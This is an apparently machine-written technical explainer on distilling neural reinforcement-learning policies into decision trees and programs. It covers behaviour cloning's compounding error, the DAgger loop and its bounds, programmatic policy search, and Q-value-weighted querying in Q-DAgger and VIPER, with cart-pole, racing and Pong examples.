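# DAgger-style querying for distilling neural policies into decision trees and programs

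## Why copying a neural policy into a tree or program can fail

In reinforcement learning, a computer learns by trial and error to collect reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps each state of the surroundings to an action. For difficult control problems, the policy is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as a rule. Policy distillation, which many researchers call policy extraction, is the attempt to copy the network into a more regular form, such as a decision tree or a short program. The network is called the teacher, and the copy is called the student.

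The simplest way to copy a neural policy is to record what it does and fit a tree to the record. This can fail even when the tree fits the record very well, as a small example shows.

### Cart-pole

Cart-pole is a standard toy problem in control. A pole stands on a cart, attached by a free hinge, and the cart slides along a track. Gymnasium, a library of test environments, includes a version based on the one Barto, Sutton and Anderson described. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step the policy pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle, or after 500 steps (200 in an older version).

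A policy's return is its expected total reward over an episode, here at most 500. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in an episode. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action once and then following the teacher. When the pole is almost upright, both pushes have nearly the same Q-value, because a competent teacher can undo a wrong push at the next step. When the pole is at 11 degrees and falling, the two Q-values may differ by all the reward left in the episode.

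The state distribution of a policy is how often each state occurs when that policy runs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it as the distribution of states at each step t, given that the policy chose every earlier action, averaged over the T steps. A good network keeps the pole within a degree or two of upright, so large tilts hardly occur in its distribution. A worse policy often produces them, even though the physics is the same.

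### Trees and programs as policies

A decision tree sends each state through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, and the leaf names the action. Cart-pole needs very little of this. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extracted a tree with three nodes, one test and two leaves, that earned the full 200 on a variant in which the cart also has to travel to the right. A tree of that shape could look like this (the test is only an illustration):

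```
pole's angular velocity > 0 ?
  yes -> push right
  no  -> push left
```

A program can do the same job and can also combine variables, which an ordinary tree cannot do in a single test:

```
score = angle + 0.3 * angular_velocity
if score > 0: push right
else:         push left
```

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) includes a program of this kind for Mountain Car, a task where a car has to get out of a valley. The program computes three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity, one for each action, and takes the action with the largest sum.

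Some people distill a policy into a tree or program so that they can read it, but a tree can still be too large to read. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and prune them because they think a policy should be "compact enough to read and simulate". The last cut to their cart-pole tree reduced it from eight leaves to six without hurting performance. Kohler and colleagues distinguish the work of computing one action by hand from the work of reading the whole policy. Computing an action can be easy even in a large tree that is hard to read, because each state follows a single branch.

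Others copy a policy into a tree so that they can prove things about it. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) train decision trees to copy the networks that steer teams of simulated drones. They do this because formally checking a neural network is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. Bastani and colleagues chose trees because existing proof software can handle their regular structure.

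After distillation, one can either deploy the tree in place of the network or keep the network running and use the tree as a surrogate to explain or reason about it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the tree as a surrogate, a readable source from which to extract a description of the agent's behaviour. A deployed tree only has to do the task well, but a surrogate has to reproduce what the network does, including its mistakes.

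### Two meanings of fidelity

That difference hides behind the word "fidelity", which researchers use for two separate measurements.

Farooq and Iqbal report the agreement rate, the share of states in which the tree and the network choose the same action. For teams of five drones, they get 97.9% on 20,000 held-out state-action pairs. Ringer and Tokic compare returns instead. Their cart-pole tree averages 488 (± 59) against the network's 500, so the student's shortfall, the teacher's return minus the student's, is 12.

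A student can earn a high return without closely copying its teacher. On LunarLander, a task of landing a small spacecraft, Ringer and Tokic distilled a network with a return of 149 into a tree with a return of 233. They suspect that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalized better. A tree that copied the network in every state would have earned the same return, so this tree is a good replacement for the network but a doubtful explanation of it. The rest of this section covers the opposite case, in which a student agrees with its teacher almost everywhere and still fails the task.

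Agreement rate and return are both hard to interpret without knowing which states they were measured on. A tree can agree with the network far more often on the states the network visits than on the states the tree visits when it is in control. Farooq and Iqbal fit their trees in a single pass to recorded episodes, so their 97.9% is evidently agreement on states the network visits. Return depends on the starting states. Gymnasium starts every cart-pole episode with all four state variables between −0.05 and 0.05, which means a nearly upright pole on a nearly still cart. A perfect return of 500 from those starts is not evidence that the tree can balance a pole that starts at ten degrees.

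### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

Behaviour cloning runs the teacher for a number of episodes and records each state with the action the teacher chose. It then fits the student to these pairs as a classification problem, with the state as the input and the action as the label. For trees, the usual fitting algorithm is CART, which builds the tree from the top down and picks the test at each node that best separates the labels. CART aims to reduce the student's error averaged over the teacher's state distribution.

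In standard learning theory, a classifier with low error on a large enough training set will also have low error on new examples, provided they come from the same distribution as the training set. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that imitation breaks this assumption, because the student's actions influence which states it meets next.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes this failure in a racing game, where a linear rule learns to steer from screenshots of a person driving. The rule leaves the track three or four times a lap, and more recordings of good driving do not fix this. When the rule steers slightly differently from the person, the car moves off the centre of the road and the screen shows a view that is rare in the training data. Another error then becomes more likely, and that error takes the car to an even rarer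 view. A linear rule is expressive enough for the task, and its error on held-out screenshots is close to its training error, so it has not overfitted.

A cart-pole tree would fail in the same way. A tree assigns every state to a leaf, even a state unlike anything in the training data, and its output doesn't show that it is extrapolating. If the network never let the pole tilt past two degrees, a tilt of nine degrees would still reach a leaf, and that leaf's action would come from states with much smaller tilts that fell on the same side of a few thresholds.

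Ross and Bagnell put a number on the damage. Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the teacher's states, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Write J for the expected total cost of an episode. Then

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε.

The bound holds because the student meets exactly the states the teacher would have met until the two first disagree. The error rates at the T steps add up to Tε, so the chance that the student has disagreed with the teacher by any given step is at most Tε. After that, the student's loss can exceed the teacher's by at most 1 per step. The expected extra loss is therefore at most Tε at each of T steps, or T²ε in total.

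Take T = 100 and ε = 0.01. If mistakes did not compound, the student would make one bad move per episode on average. Suppose instead that a single mistake leaves it lost for the rest of the episode. The chance that it is still on course after t steps is 0.99^t, so step t is bad with probability 1 − 0.99^t, and the expected number of bad steps is

Σ (1 − 0.99^t), for t from 1 to 100, ≈ 37.

The bound gives 100, the largest cost that an episode of 100 steps allows. The same arithmetic for other values shows how the damage grows:

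| Error on teacher's states (ε) | Horizon (T) | Bad steps without compounding | Bad steps if one mistake is final | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 2 | 114 | 400 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the number of bad steps, because that number grows roughly as T². In the second row, the bound allows 400 bad steps in an episode that can have at most 200. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/T.

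The bound is tight, even though 37 is well below 100. Ross and colleagues show this with an example in which the cloned policy's cost is (1 − εT) times the teacher's cost, plus T²ε. One natural reading of the formula is that all the student's mistakes fall on the first step. With probability εT, the student goes wrong at once and incurs a cost of 1 at every step. Otherwise, it incurs the same cost as the teacher. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, εT equals 1, so this student fails in every episode even though it agrees with the teacher in 99% of the teacher's states. Ross and colleagues also cite a less severe example from Kääriäinen's work on sequence prediction. Its formula fits a situation in which a second mistake cancels the first, and it still gives about 29 bad steps for the same T and ε.

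However, T²ε is only an upper bound. In cart-pole, most wrong pushes can be corrected, and a cloned tree that makes a mistake at two degrees will often recover. How badly cloning does in practice therefore has to be measured. Kohler and colleagues fitted roughly 40,000 students to existing networks and found cloning inefficient on classic control tasks and simulated robots compared with DAgger, which has the teacher label the states the student reaches. They think the difference between the teacher's states and the student's is "probably" the reason. Their averages combine trees with linear rules and small networks, so the result is weaker evidence about trees in particular.

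### When no tree can copy the network

The class of allowed students determines whether enough data from the teacher can push ε, and therefore T²ε, to zero. The problem is realizable if some student in that class copies the teacher exactly, and misspecified otherwise.

A decision tree can in principle represent very complicated policies, as Bastani and colleagues note, because it can keep adding leaves. But people who want trees usually want small ones. Each test in an ordinary tree compares one variable with one threshold, so every leaf covers a box in the state space. Where the network's action switches from left to right along a slanted or curved line, the tree has to approximate that line with a staircase, and limiting the number of leaves limits the number of steps. A small tree is therefore usually misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the network's policy exactly. Bagnell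 calls the opposite assumption, realizability, "far too strict" for machine learning in general, and it seems especially unsuitable here.

In Farooq and Iqbal's drone experiments, agreement with the network rises from 91.2% for trees of depth 10 to 97.9% at depth 15 and 98.3% at depth 20. Going from depth 15 to 20 increases each tree from about 1,800 internal nodes to about 4,200 but raises agreement by only 0.4 percentage points. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from too little data rather than too few leaves, since held-out error includes both effects. Restricting a tree's inputs also lowers agreement. When the depth-15 trees got only the drones' raw observations, without the engineered features and the messages from other drones, agreement fell to 78.2%. Those trees lacked information that the network was using, and adding leaves would not have supplied it.

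Returns show a similar pattern, though less clearly. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Ringer and Tokic's tree earned 5,023 against the network's 8,898, a gap they attribute to the limit of 1,024 leaves. Bastani and colleagues came within 5% of their network (4,014 against 4,189), but their tree had 9,757 nodes, including nearly 4,900 leaves, which is too many for a person to read. Their network was also much weaker than Ringer and Tokic's, so it may have been easier to copy.

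Misspecification keeps ε above some minimum. Farooq and Iqbal's 2.1% disagreement is low for a classifier, but their episodes last 200 steps, and at that length the bound is informative only below 0.5%. Misspecification also changes how the training data matters. A student that could copy the network everywhere would only need enough examples, whereas a small tree has to be wrong somewhere, and the mix of states in its training data largely determines where. If those states all come from the network's own runs of cart-pole, the tree uses its few leaves on nearly upright poles, where a wrong push does the least harm.

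## The case for querying the network on the student's own states

If a cart-pole tree fails because its training data contains no badly tilted poles, the data needs some. Sampling random states would be wasteful, since most combinations of positions and velocities never occur under any sensible policy. It is better to collect states by running the failing tree, because its episodes contain the tilts that its mistakes produce. The network can label those states because it computes an action for any state it is given.

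### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works like this:

1. Run the teacher for some episodes and store each state with the teacher's action.
2. Fit a student to all the pairs stored so far.
3. Run that student and record the states it reaches.
4. Compute the teacher's action in each of those states and add the new pairs to the store.
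5. Go back to step 2. After N rounds, return the student that does best in validation episodes.

In step 3 the student's own actions move the cart, even when they are wrong, and the teacher only supplies labels. Suppose the first cart-pole tree lets the pole drift to six degrees and then pushes the wrong way. The store now holds the pushes the network would have made there, and the next tree has to fit them. That tree may fail somewhere else, perhaps by running the cart off the end of the track, and the following round collects those states too.

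Keeping the old data matters because a tree fitted only to the latest student's falls might no longer balance an upright pole. Ross and colleagues saw similar instability when they ran SEARN, an earlier method, in a setting that replaces the whole policy at every round.

With a human teacher, step 4 is laborious because a person has to give the right steering angle for thousands of frames while the student drives. A neural network can label those frames with little computation, so DAgger suits distillation well. The student still has to run somewhere its mistakes do no harm, usually in a simulator.

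The full version of the algorithm also lets the teacher share control while collecting data. At each step of round i, the system follows the teacher's action with probability β_i and the student's otherwise. β is normally 1 in the first round, when there is no trained student, which gives step 1 above. The simplest choice is to set it to 0 afterwards. Reducing it more slowly can help because the first few students are poor and may spend their time in states that later students never reach. In Super Mario Bros., for example, early students left Mario stuck against the same obstacle for long stretches, which filled the data with near-copies of one situation. Halving β each round increased the average distance per stage only slightly, from 2,980 with the simple version to 3,030, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Multiplying β by 0.9 each round, a much slower decline, delayed learning noticeably.

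The Mario experiment also shows that cloning doesn't teach a student to recover from situations the teacher avoids. The teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before an obstacle. A cloned student therefore had no example of what to do when already pressed against one, and more recordings of the teacher did not supply any. With DAgger, students in earlier rounds got stuck against obstacles, and students in later rounds learned from those situations how to get free.

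Ross and colleagues got a cleaner result in the racing game Super Tux Kart, using the same kind of linear steering rule as in Bagnell's example. They added one lap of data per round. Extra laps from the human driver again did not improve cloning, whereas DAgger's student almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. The student trained with SMILe, a rival method that randomly mixes the policies from all its rounds, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

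### What the theorem guarantees

The ε in the cloning bound, T²ε, is the error rate on the teacher's states. If ε is instead the error rate on the student's own states, Ross and colleagues derive a better bound with a short argument.

Imagine a series of mixed policies. The first is the teacher alone. The next lets the student choose one action and then hands over to the teacher, the one after that lets the student choose two, and so on until the student controls all T steps. Neighbouring policies in this series differ in a single action, which the student chooses in a state that the student itself has reached, and the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If student and teacher agree in that state, the difference costs nothing. If they disagree, it costs at most u, the recovery cost: the most return that one wrong action can lose when the teacher takes over at once. Adding up all T differences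 gives

shortfall ≤ uTε.

The remaining problem is to find a student with a low error rate on its own states. This is circular, because every retraining changes the student and therefore the states it visits. Ross and colleagues treat it as online learning, in which a learner commits to a choice each round before finding out which loss function applies. Here the choice is a student, and the loss is its disagreement with the teacher on the states it visits. Over many rounds, a no-regret learner's average loss approaches ε_N, the average loss of the best fixed student in hindsight. At least one student in the sequence must do as well as the learner's average, so its loss on its own states is close to ε_N.

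DAgger's learner simply picks the student that best fits everything gathered so far. This has no regret in the limit if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction as one varies the student's parameters. One more round of data then shifts the best fit only slightly. The loss must also be an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when student and teacher disagree and 0 when they agree. Under these conditions, and with unlimited episodes in each round, about uT rounds are enough for

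shortfall ≤ uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an amount that does not grow with the horizon. The number of rounds follows from the rate of learning: regret shrinks roughly as 1/N, the first bound multiplies it by uT, and N therefore has to be about uT for the product to stay constant. The mixing parameter hardly matters, provided that its average over the rounds goes to zero.

The usual tree-fitting algorithms and the program search described below do not meet the convexity condition, and a later section covers what can be proved for them. Even for linear students, which the theorem does cover, its guarantee requires more rounds than are needed in practice. A lap of Super Tux Kart takes roughly 1,000 steps. If one lap is an episode, the guarantee requires on the order of 1,000 rounds even when u is 1, whereas the kart stopped falling after 15. With only a fixed number of episodes per round,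 the requirement rises to the order of u²T².

Comparing uTε_N directly with T²ε can also mislead, because the two error rates refer to different states. In an invented cart-pole case with T = 100, a small tree might disagree with the network on only 0.1% of the network's own states, nearly all of them easy, which gives a cloning bound of 10. The states gathered by successive failing students are more varied, and the best tree of the same size might disagree on 3% of them. With u = 5, DAgger's leading term is then 15. A student that can copy the teacher exactly doesn't have this problem, since ε_N is zero whichever states come up, but a small tree usually can't copy the teacher exactly.

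### Recovery cost

Most of the bound's advantage over cloning depends on u. With T = 100 and a loss of 0.01, the leading term uTε_N is 1 if u = 1 and 100 if u = 100. The cloning bound, T²ε, is also 100 at the same error rate. When a mistake cannot be undone, the guarantee for querying is no better than for cloning.

The size of u depends on the task and the teacher. Ross and colleagues point out that u stays small if the teacher, after taking over, returns to its usual states within a few steps. They make this precise for systems in which the effect of the starting state fades exponentially under the teacher's control. If it fades at a rate δ per step, u is on the order of 1/(1 − e^(−δ)). At δ = 0.1, this is about 10, regardless of the episode's length.

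In cart-pole, most wrong pushes do almost no harm, but u is a maximum over every state the student could reach. A single state in which a wrong push makes the pole certain to fall is enough to bring u close to T, even if the student reaches that state once in a thousand episodes. The bound counts every disagreement as if it were as harmful as the worst one, so it can be very pessimistic about a student whose mistakes are mostly harmless.

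When a kart falls off the track in Super Tux Kart, the game puts it back in the middle. Every mistake is therefore recoverable, so DAgger's most impressive early result comes from a task that suits it unusually well.

### Tests on rules and trees

The students in those two games were linear rules. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) tests the approach directly on students closer to trees. It distils networks with continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, into oblique trees, where each internal node compares a weighted sum of variables with a threshold. Each leaf holds a linear formula instead of a fixed action. Its version of DAgger keeps only the states where the student's action is far from the network's, groups similar states together, and adds noisy copies of them to the data.

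On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, removing the loop cut the return of a depth-2 student from 90% of the network's to 72%. A depth-3 student trained without the loop reached only 73%, although it was slightly larger than the depth-2 student trained with the loop. On Pendulum, a simpler task, removing the loop changed nothing at any depth from 1 to 4.

However, even without the loop, the students trained on noisy variations of the network's states, labelled by the network, so the comparison is not quite with behaviour cloning. The variations gave them some examples slightly off the network's usual trajectories, which may have been enough for Pendulum but clearly was not for Swimmer.

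In the same experiments, querying was not enough for ordinary CART trees to learn the inverted double pendulum, in which a cart balances two poles hinged end to end. Trained with a DAgger loop, these trees never got above 5% of the network's return, even at depth 20, while an oblique tree of depth 3 matched the network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest that small deviations in the action have a large effect on the poles' stability. In terms of the bound, a tree with constant outputs has a high ε_N here and the task has a high u, and more queries reduce neither.

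Kohler and colleagues provide broader but less specific evidence. They found that DAgger outperformed cloning when both had the same total budget, either 50,000 or 100,000 steps, so the advantage cannot come from extra data. They returned the last student instead of the best one, a shortcut the theorem does not cover because it guarantees only that some student in the sequence is good.

DAgger is also used to train surrogates, including the explanatory tree in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. If such a tree never controls the agent, a bound on how much worse it would perform than the network is irrelevant, and there is much less reason to train it on the states it would visit.

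### Searching for programs instead of fitting trees

A tree learner can refit a whole tree in seconds. Programs usually have no comparable routine, because changing one line can alter the behaviour completely. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) addressed this with neurally directed program search, a local search guided by a trained network.

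The programs take a history of sensor readings as input, so an action can depend on the past. The language has constants, variables and basic operators such as addition and comparison. It also has `peek`, which returns the reading from a chosen time step, and `fold`, which combines a sequence into a single value, for example by summing it.

This language allows far too many programs to search. The user therefore supplies a sketch, a restricted grammar that fixes the general shape of the program. For TORCS, a car-racing simulator, the sketch allows PID controllers and conditions for switching between them. A PID controller, a standard engineering device, computes a correction from the current error, the sum of recent errors, and the change since the last reading. The search has to find the conditions and all the numbers.

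The acceleration program it found for a track called Aalborg looks like this in simplified notation:

```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:  target = 0.44
else:                                target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  * (target - rpm)
             + 0.01  * (sum of the last five values of target - rpm)
             + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

The program sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly on the centre line. It uses two of the 29 available sensors.

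One could search for such a program by its reward alone, but reward adds up over a whole lap and can jump about erratically when the program changes a little. Verma and colleagues instead minimize the distance between the program and the network over a set H of histories:

d = Σ ‖program(h) − network(h)‖, for all h in H.

At the start, H contains one lap driven by the network. The search collects several programs that imitate the network closely on this lap, tries them out in the simulator, and starts from the one with the highest reward. Each round then has three steps:

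1. The current program drives a lap, and the network labels every observation from it. These pairs go into H. Verma and colleagues call this step input augmentation.
2. The search builds templates from the current program. It replaces the constants with unknowns, removes some subexpressions and regenerates them from the sketch, trying shorter ones first.
3. For each template, it looks for the constants that bring the program closest to the network on H. For this it uses Bayesian optimization, which models the results so far to decide which values to try next. The best program becomes the current one.

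The search stops when a round no longer improves the reward, and it returns the program from before that round.

Input augmentation is Verma and colleagues' term for on-policy querying, and they credit DAgger as the inspiration. They stress that imitation learning tries to match the teacher, while their search uses the teacher only as a guide to a program with a high reward. The network stays fixed, unlike in PROPEL, a successor that a later section covers.

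### The racing ablation

Verma and colleagues tested what each ingredient contributes by removing it. They ran every variant on two tracks, the easier CG-Speedway-1 and the harder Aalborg, with a limit of 12 hours. Lap times are in minutes and seconds:

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (teacher) | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Full program search | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Without if-then branches | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
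| Without the teacher | 2:07.09 | none finished |
| Without input augmentation | none finished | none finished |
| Without the sketch | none finished | none finished |

Without input augmentation, the search imitated the network only on the network's own states, and it found no program that could complete a lap of either track. Verma and colleagues explain that the search then gets no guidance once the program strays even slightly from the network's path. On the easier track, this was worse than searching on reward alone, which eventually produced a slow but working driver.

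However, the ablation does not separate the effect of the program's own states from the effect of more data, because without input augmentation H never grows beyond the network's first lap. Verma and colleagues do not report a variant that adds more of the network's laps instead. In the Super Tux Kart experiment, which included that comparison, extra teacher laps did not help, so the program's own states probably made the difference in TORCS too. The table also gives one figure per entry with no spread, which matters little for the failures but makes the 0.04-second difference between the second and third rows meaningless.

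Querying did not close the gap between the program and the network. The program was about 13% slower than the network on CG-Speedway-1 and 45% slower on Aalborg, although it compares better on new tracks and with blocked sensors, as a later section shows. The sketch may explain part of the gap, since it might not allow a faster program. The search may also contribute, and results from cart-pole suggest by how much. In the 200-step version, the network averaged 197.5. Programs averaged 143 when Bayesian optimization chose their constants and 183 when a logical constraint solver did. Both searches queried the network in the same way, so the 40-point difference comes from how well each fitted the network's answers.

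### When the network's labels are poor

This approach relies on the network outputting good actions in states that the student's mistakes produce, which the network may have rarely or never seen in training. For example, a network trained only on clean driving may output near-nonsense in a skid, even though an experienced driver could explain how to get out of it.

A trained agent can fail in states that other agents handle well. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) tested this by having one agent take over partway through another's run. All the agents were competent and had trained independently on the same task. On Humanoid, a simulated walking body, an agent that failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests failed from 81.6% of the states that other agents had reached. Those agents were coping well when the takeover happened, so it was possible to succeed from these states.

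Humanoid is the paper's showcase example. A student in a DAgger loop imitates the network that labels its states, so its early mistakes probably leave it closer to the states the network was trained on than an independently trained agent would be. A small tree can still end up far from those states, especially in the first rounds, which is one more reason to let the network share control for a while.

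The theorem still holds despite this objection, but its guarantee is weaker. Recovery cost assumes that the actual teacher takes over, with all its weaknesses. If the network cannot recover from a nine-degree tilt, then the push that led to nine degrees was a serious mistake, and u is large. To this extent, poor labels and a high recovery cost are the same problem. One can test for both in a simulator by running the student for part of an episode, handing control to the network, and checking whether the network recovers. Fitting the network's labels in states where it regularly fails to recover is a poor use of a small tree's few leaves.

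The racing results suggest that labels need not be perfect. Verma and colleagues' network crashed on tracks it had not trained on, yet their search found a working driving program only when it used the network's labels for the program's bad laps. Their search and ORCAID's loop also check the reward after each round and return to the previous student if the new one does worse. This protects the final result from a bad batch of labels, though it does not identify which labels were bad.

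The other remedy is to train the network more broadly before distilling it. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* proposes restarting some training episodes from states the agent visited earlier, chosen using its Q-values. For agents trained with soft actor-critic, this cut the failure rate after a takeover by more than a factor of three in most settings. It didn't hurt ordinary performance or require more interaction with the environment.

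## The case for weighting each query by what a mistake costs

DAgger's loss counts every disagreement with the network equally, so in cart-pole, a mistake when the pole is upright counts as much as one when it is about to fall. A small tree can't avoid every mistake, but it should get the critical states right, meaning those where a wrong action greatly reduces return. DAgger's loss does not favor such a tree over one that makes the same number of mistakes in critical states.

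Many networks could return more than the right action when queried. A network trained by Q-learning estimates the Q-value of every action, so it can also return an estimate of how much worse each wrong action is. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues used these estimates in Q-DAgger, for which they proved a guarantee, and in VIPER, which adapts Q-DAgger to decision trees.

### The cost of each action adds up to the shortfall

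V(s) is the teacher's expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the teacher. The difference V(s) − Q(s, a) is the expected return lost by choosing a in s. It is zero when a is the teacher's own action.

Now let the student run for T steps. At step t it is in state s_t, takes action a_t and earns reward r_t. By definition, Q(s_t, a_t) is this reward plus the teacher's expected value in the next state. On average, the cost of the step is therefore

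V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t) = V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}) − r_t.

When these costs are added up over the episode, each intermediate V appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is V(s_0), minus the value at the end of the episode, minus the sum of the rewards. V(s_0) is the teacher's return, the value at the end is zero because there is nothing left to earn, and the rewards average out to the student's return. Hence

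shortfall = T × average of [V(s) − Q(s, student's action)],

where the average runs over the student's own states.

DAgger's bound, uTε, follows from this equality by replacing V − Q at every disagreement with the recovery cost u. The shortfall can also be negative, because V − Q is below zero wherever the student picks a better action than the teacher. The student can then earn more reward than the teacher.

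*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) swaps the teacher and student in the identity, so it averages over the teacher's states and needs the student's Q-values. On a key-and-door task with 16,944 reachable states, small enough for exact calculation, this gave a bound on the lost return that was tighter, by a median factor of about 13,700, than a worst-case bound based on counting disagreements.

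### A student that is nearly always right and earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which the number of disagreements ranks two students the wrong way round. The example has an adjustable size k, a horizon T = 3(k + 1) and a small constant α. With k = 9 and α = 0.5, it is a corridor of 19 cells and an episode of 30 steps:

```
dead end              start               reward 29.5
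  [-9]  [-8]  [-7] ... [0] ... [7]  [8]  [9]
          |
      reward 30
```

The teacher walks left to cell −8 and steps down, earning a return of 30. The student can be only one of two policies, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. Neither can copy the teacher, so the problem is misspecified.

The left-going student agrees with the teacher until cell −8, where its next step enters the dead end and lowers the return by 30. The right-going student disagrees from the start, but its first eight steps don't lower the return, because the teacher could still turn round and reach the larger reward in time. Its ninth step, from cell 8 to cell 9, leaves only the smaller reward within reach and lowers the return by 0.5.

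| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that differ from the teacher's | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sum of V − Q over the episode | 30 | 0.5 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |

In a longer corridor, the left-going student's disagreement rate falls towards zero, but its return remains zero.

### From the exact cost to a weight

The exact cost is awkward to train on because it depends on which action the student will choose. Q-DAgger replaces it with an upper limit that depends only on the state:

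weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

the cost of the worst available action. Each disagreement in state s then counts weight(s) instead of 1, and the rest is DAgger, with the teacher in control only in the first round. The guarantee becomes

shortfall ≤ Tε_N + O(1),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε_N is now the best-in-class loss measured with these weights. It needs a number of rounds on the order of T² times the square of the largest weight.

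The recovery cost is now part of ε_N, so a high cost counts only as often as the student errs in states that have it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cart-pole student with T = 200 disagrees with the network in 5% of its states at a recovery cost of 0.1 each, and in 0.01% at a recovery cost of 150. The weighted sum is 200 × (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 150) = 4. DAgger's formula gives 150 × 200 × 0.0501, or about 1,500, even though the maximum reward for an episode is 200.

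With two actions, as in cart-pole, the weight is exact, since there is only one way to be wrong. With three or more, it treats a mild mistake as if it were the worst one, and in the corridor this undoes the benefit. The example also allows a third action, down, and in every cell but −8 this ends the episode with no reward. The worst action therefore loses 30 in all 17 cells from −8 to 8, every cell gets the same weight, and the left-going student again looks nine times better than the right-going one. Removing the useless actions would not fully fix this. At cell −8, a step to the right loses nothing, because the teacher can step back, yet it gets a weight of 30, the same as the step into the dead end. So the example is a good argument for weighting by the exact loss, which is all that Bastani and colleagues' theorem about it claims, but a poor argument for the weight their algorithms use.

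### VIPER line by line

VIPER applies these weights to trees:

```
data = empty
student = teacher
repeat N times:
    run the student for M episodes and record its states
    label each state with the teacher's action
    add the labelled states to data
    sample from data, with probability proportional to weight(s)
    student = tree fitted to the sample with CART
return the tree that does best in validation
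```

Only the sampling line differs from the DAgger loop. Suppose the store holds 990 states with a nearly upright pole and a weight of 0.1 each, and ten tilted states with a weight of 50 each. A tree that gets all ten tilted states wrong has an error rate of only 1% on the store. In the sample, the tilted states make up 500/599, or 83%, so a tree that gets them all wrong fits the sample badly. Bastani and colleagues chose sampling, which on average has the same effect as a weighted loss, because it leaves the tree learner unchanged. But the sample then consists largely of copies of ten states, so a bad label or a badly estimated Q-value in one of them strongly influences the tree.

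CART then fits the tree. At the root, it tries every variable with every useful threshold and measures how mixed the labels would be in the two resulting groups. A common measure is the Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each label. It is 0 if a group contains a single label and 0.5 if a group is split evenly between two labels. CART keeps the test that gives the lowest average impurity and repeats the procedure inside each group until it reaches a limit on depth or leaves, or until no group is mixed. Because CART is greedy and never revises a test, it can miss one that helps only in combination with a later test. Weighting changes how much each state counts, but it does not fix this weakness.

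Choosing the best tree at the end matters because later trees can be worse than earlier ones. Q-DAgger's theorem, like DAgger's, requires a convex loss, so it does not apply to VIPER's trees.

### Teachers without a Q-function

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO produce a network that outputs a probability for each action but no Q-values. For such teachers, Bastani and colleagues set Q(s, a) = log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the teacher chooses action a in state s.

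The substitution comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets an extra reward for keeping its behaviour random. The best policy in that setting chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Taking logarithms gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − c(s), where c(s) is the same for all actions in a state. VIPER's weight uses only differences between actions in one state, so c(s) drops out.

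For a teacher trained in another way, log π measures confidence, and the weight becomes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the most and least likely actions. Ordinary training can make a network assign a high probability to an action with a tiny but consistent advantage. For example, it might push a nearly upright pole to the left with probability 0.99, even if a wrong push there does almost no harm. The weight is then ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6. At eleven degrees, a tilt that was rare in training, the same network might choose with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. VIPER would therefore draw the harmless state about eleven times as often as the critical one.

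The network's confidence may still reflect how much return a mistake would lose in many states. A user can check this in a simulator by forcing each action in a sample of states, letting the network take over, and comparing the returns with the network's log-probabilities for those actions.

### Tree sizes and returns in the original experiments

Bastani and colleagues' main test of the weighting used Atari Pong. The tree received seven numbers describing the ball and its own paddle, while the teacher was a deep Q-network that worked from images and always won 21 to 0. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of 10 episodes. For both VIPER and DAgger, Bastani and colleagues trained trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score:

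| Score (maximum 21) | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

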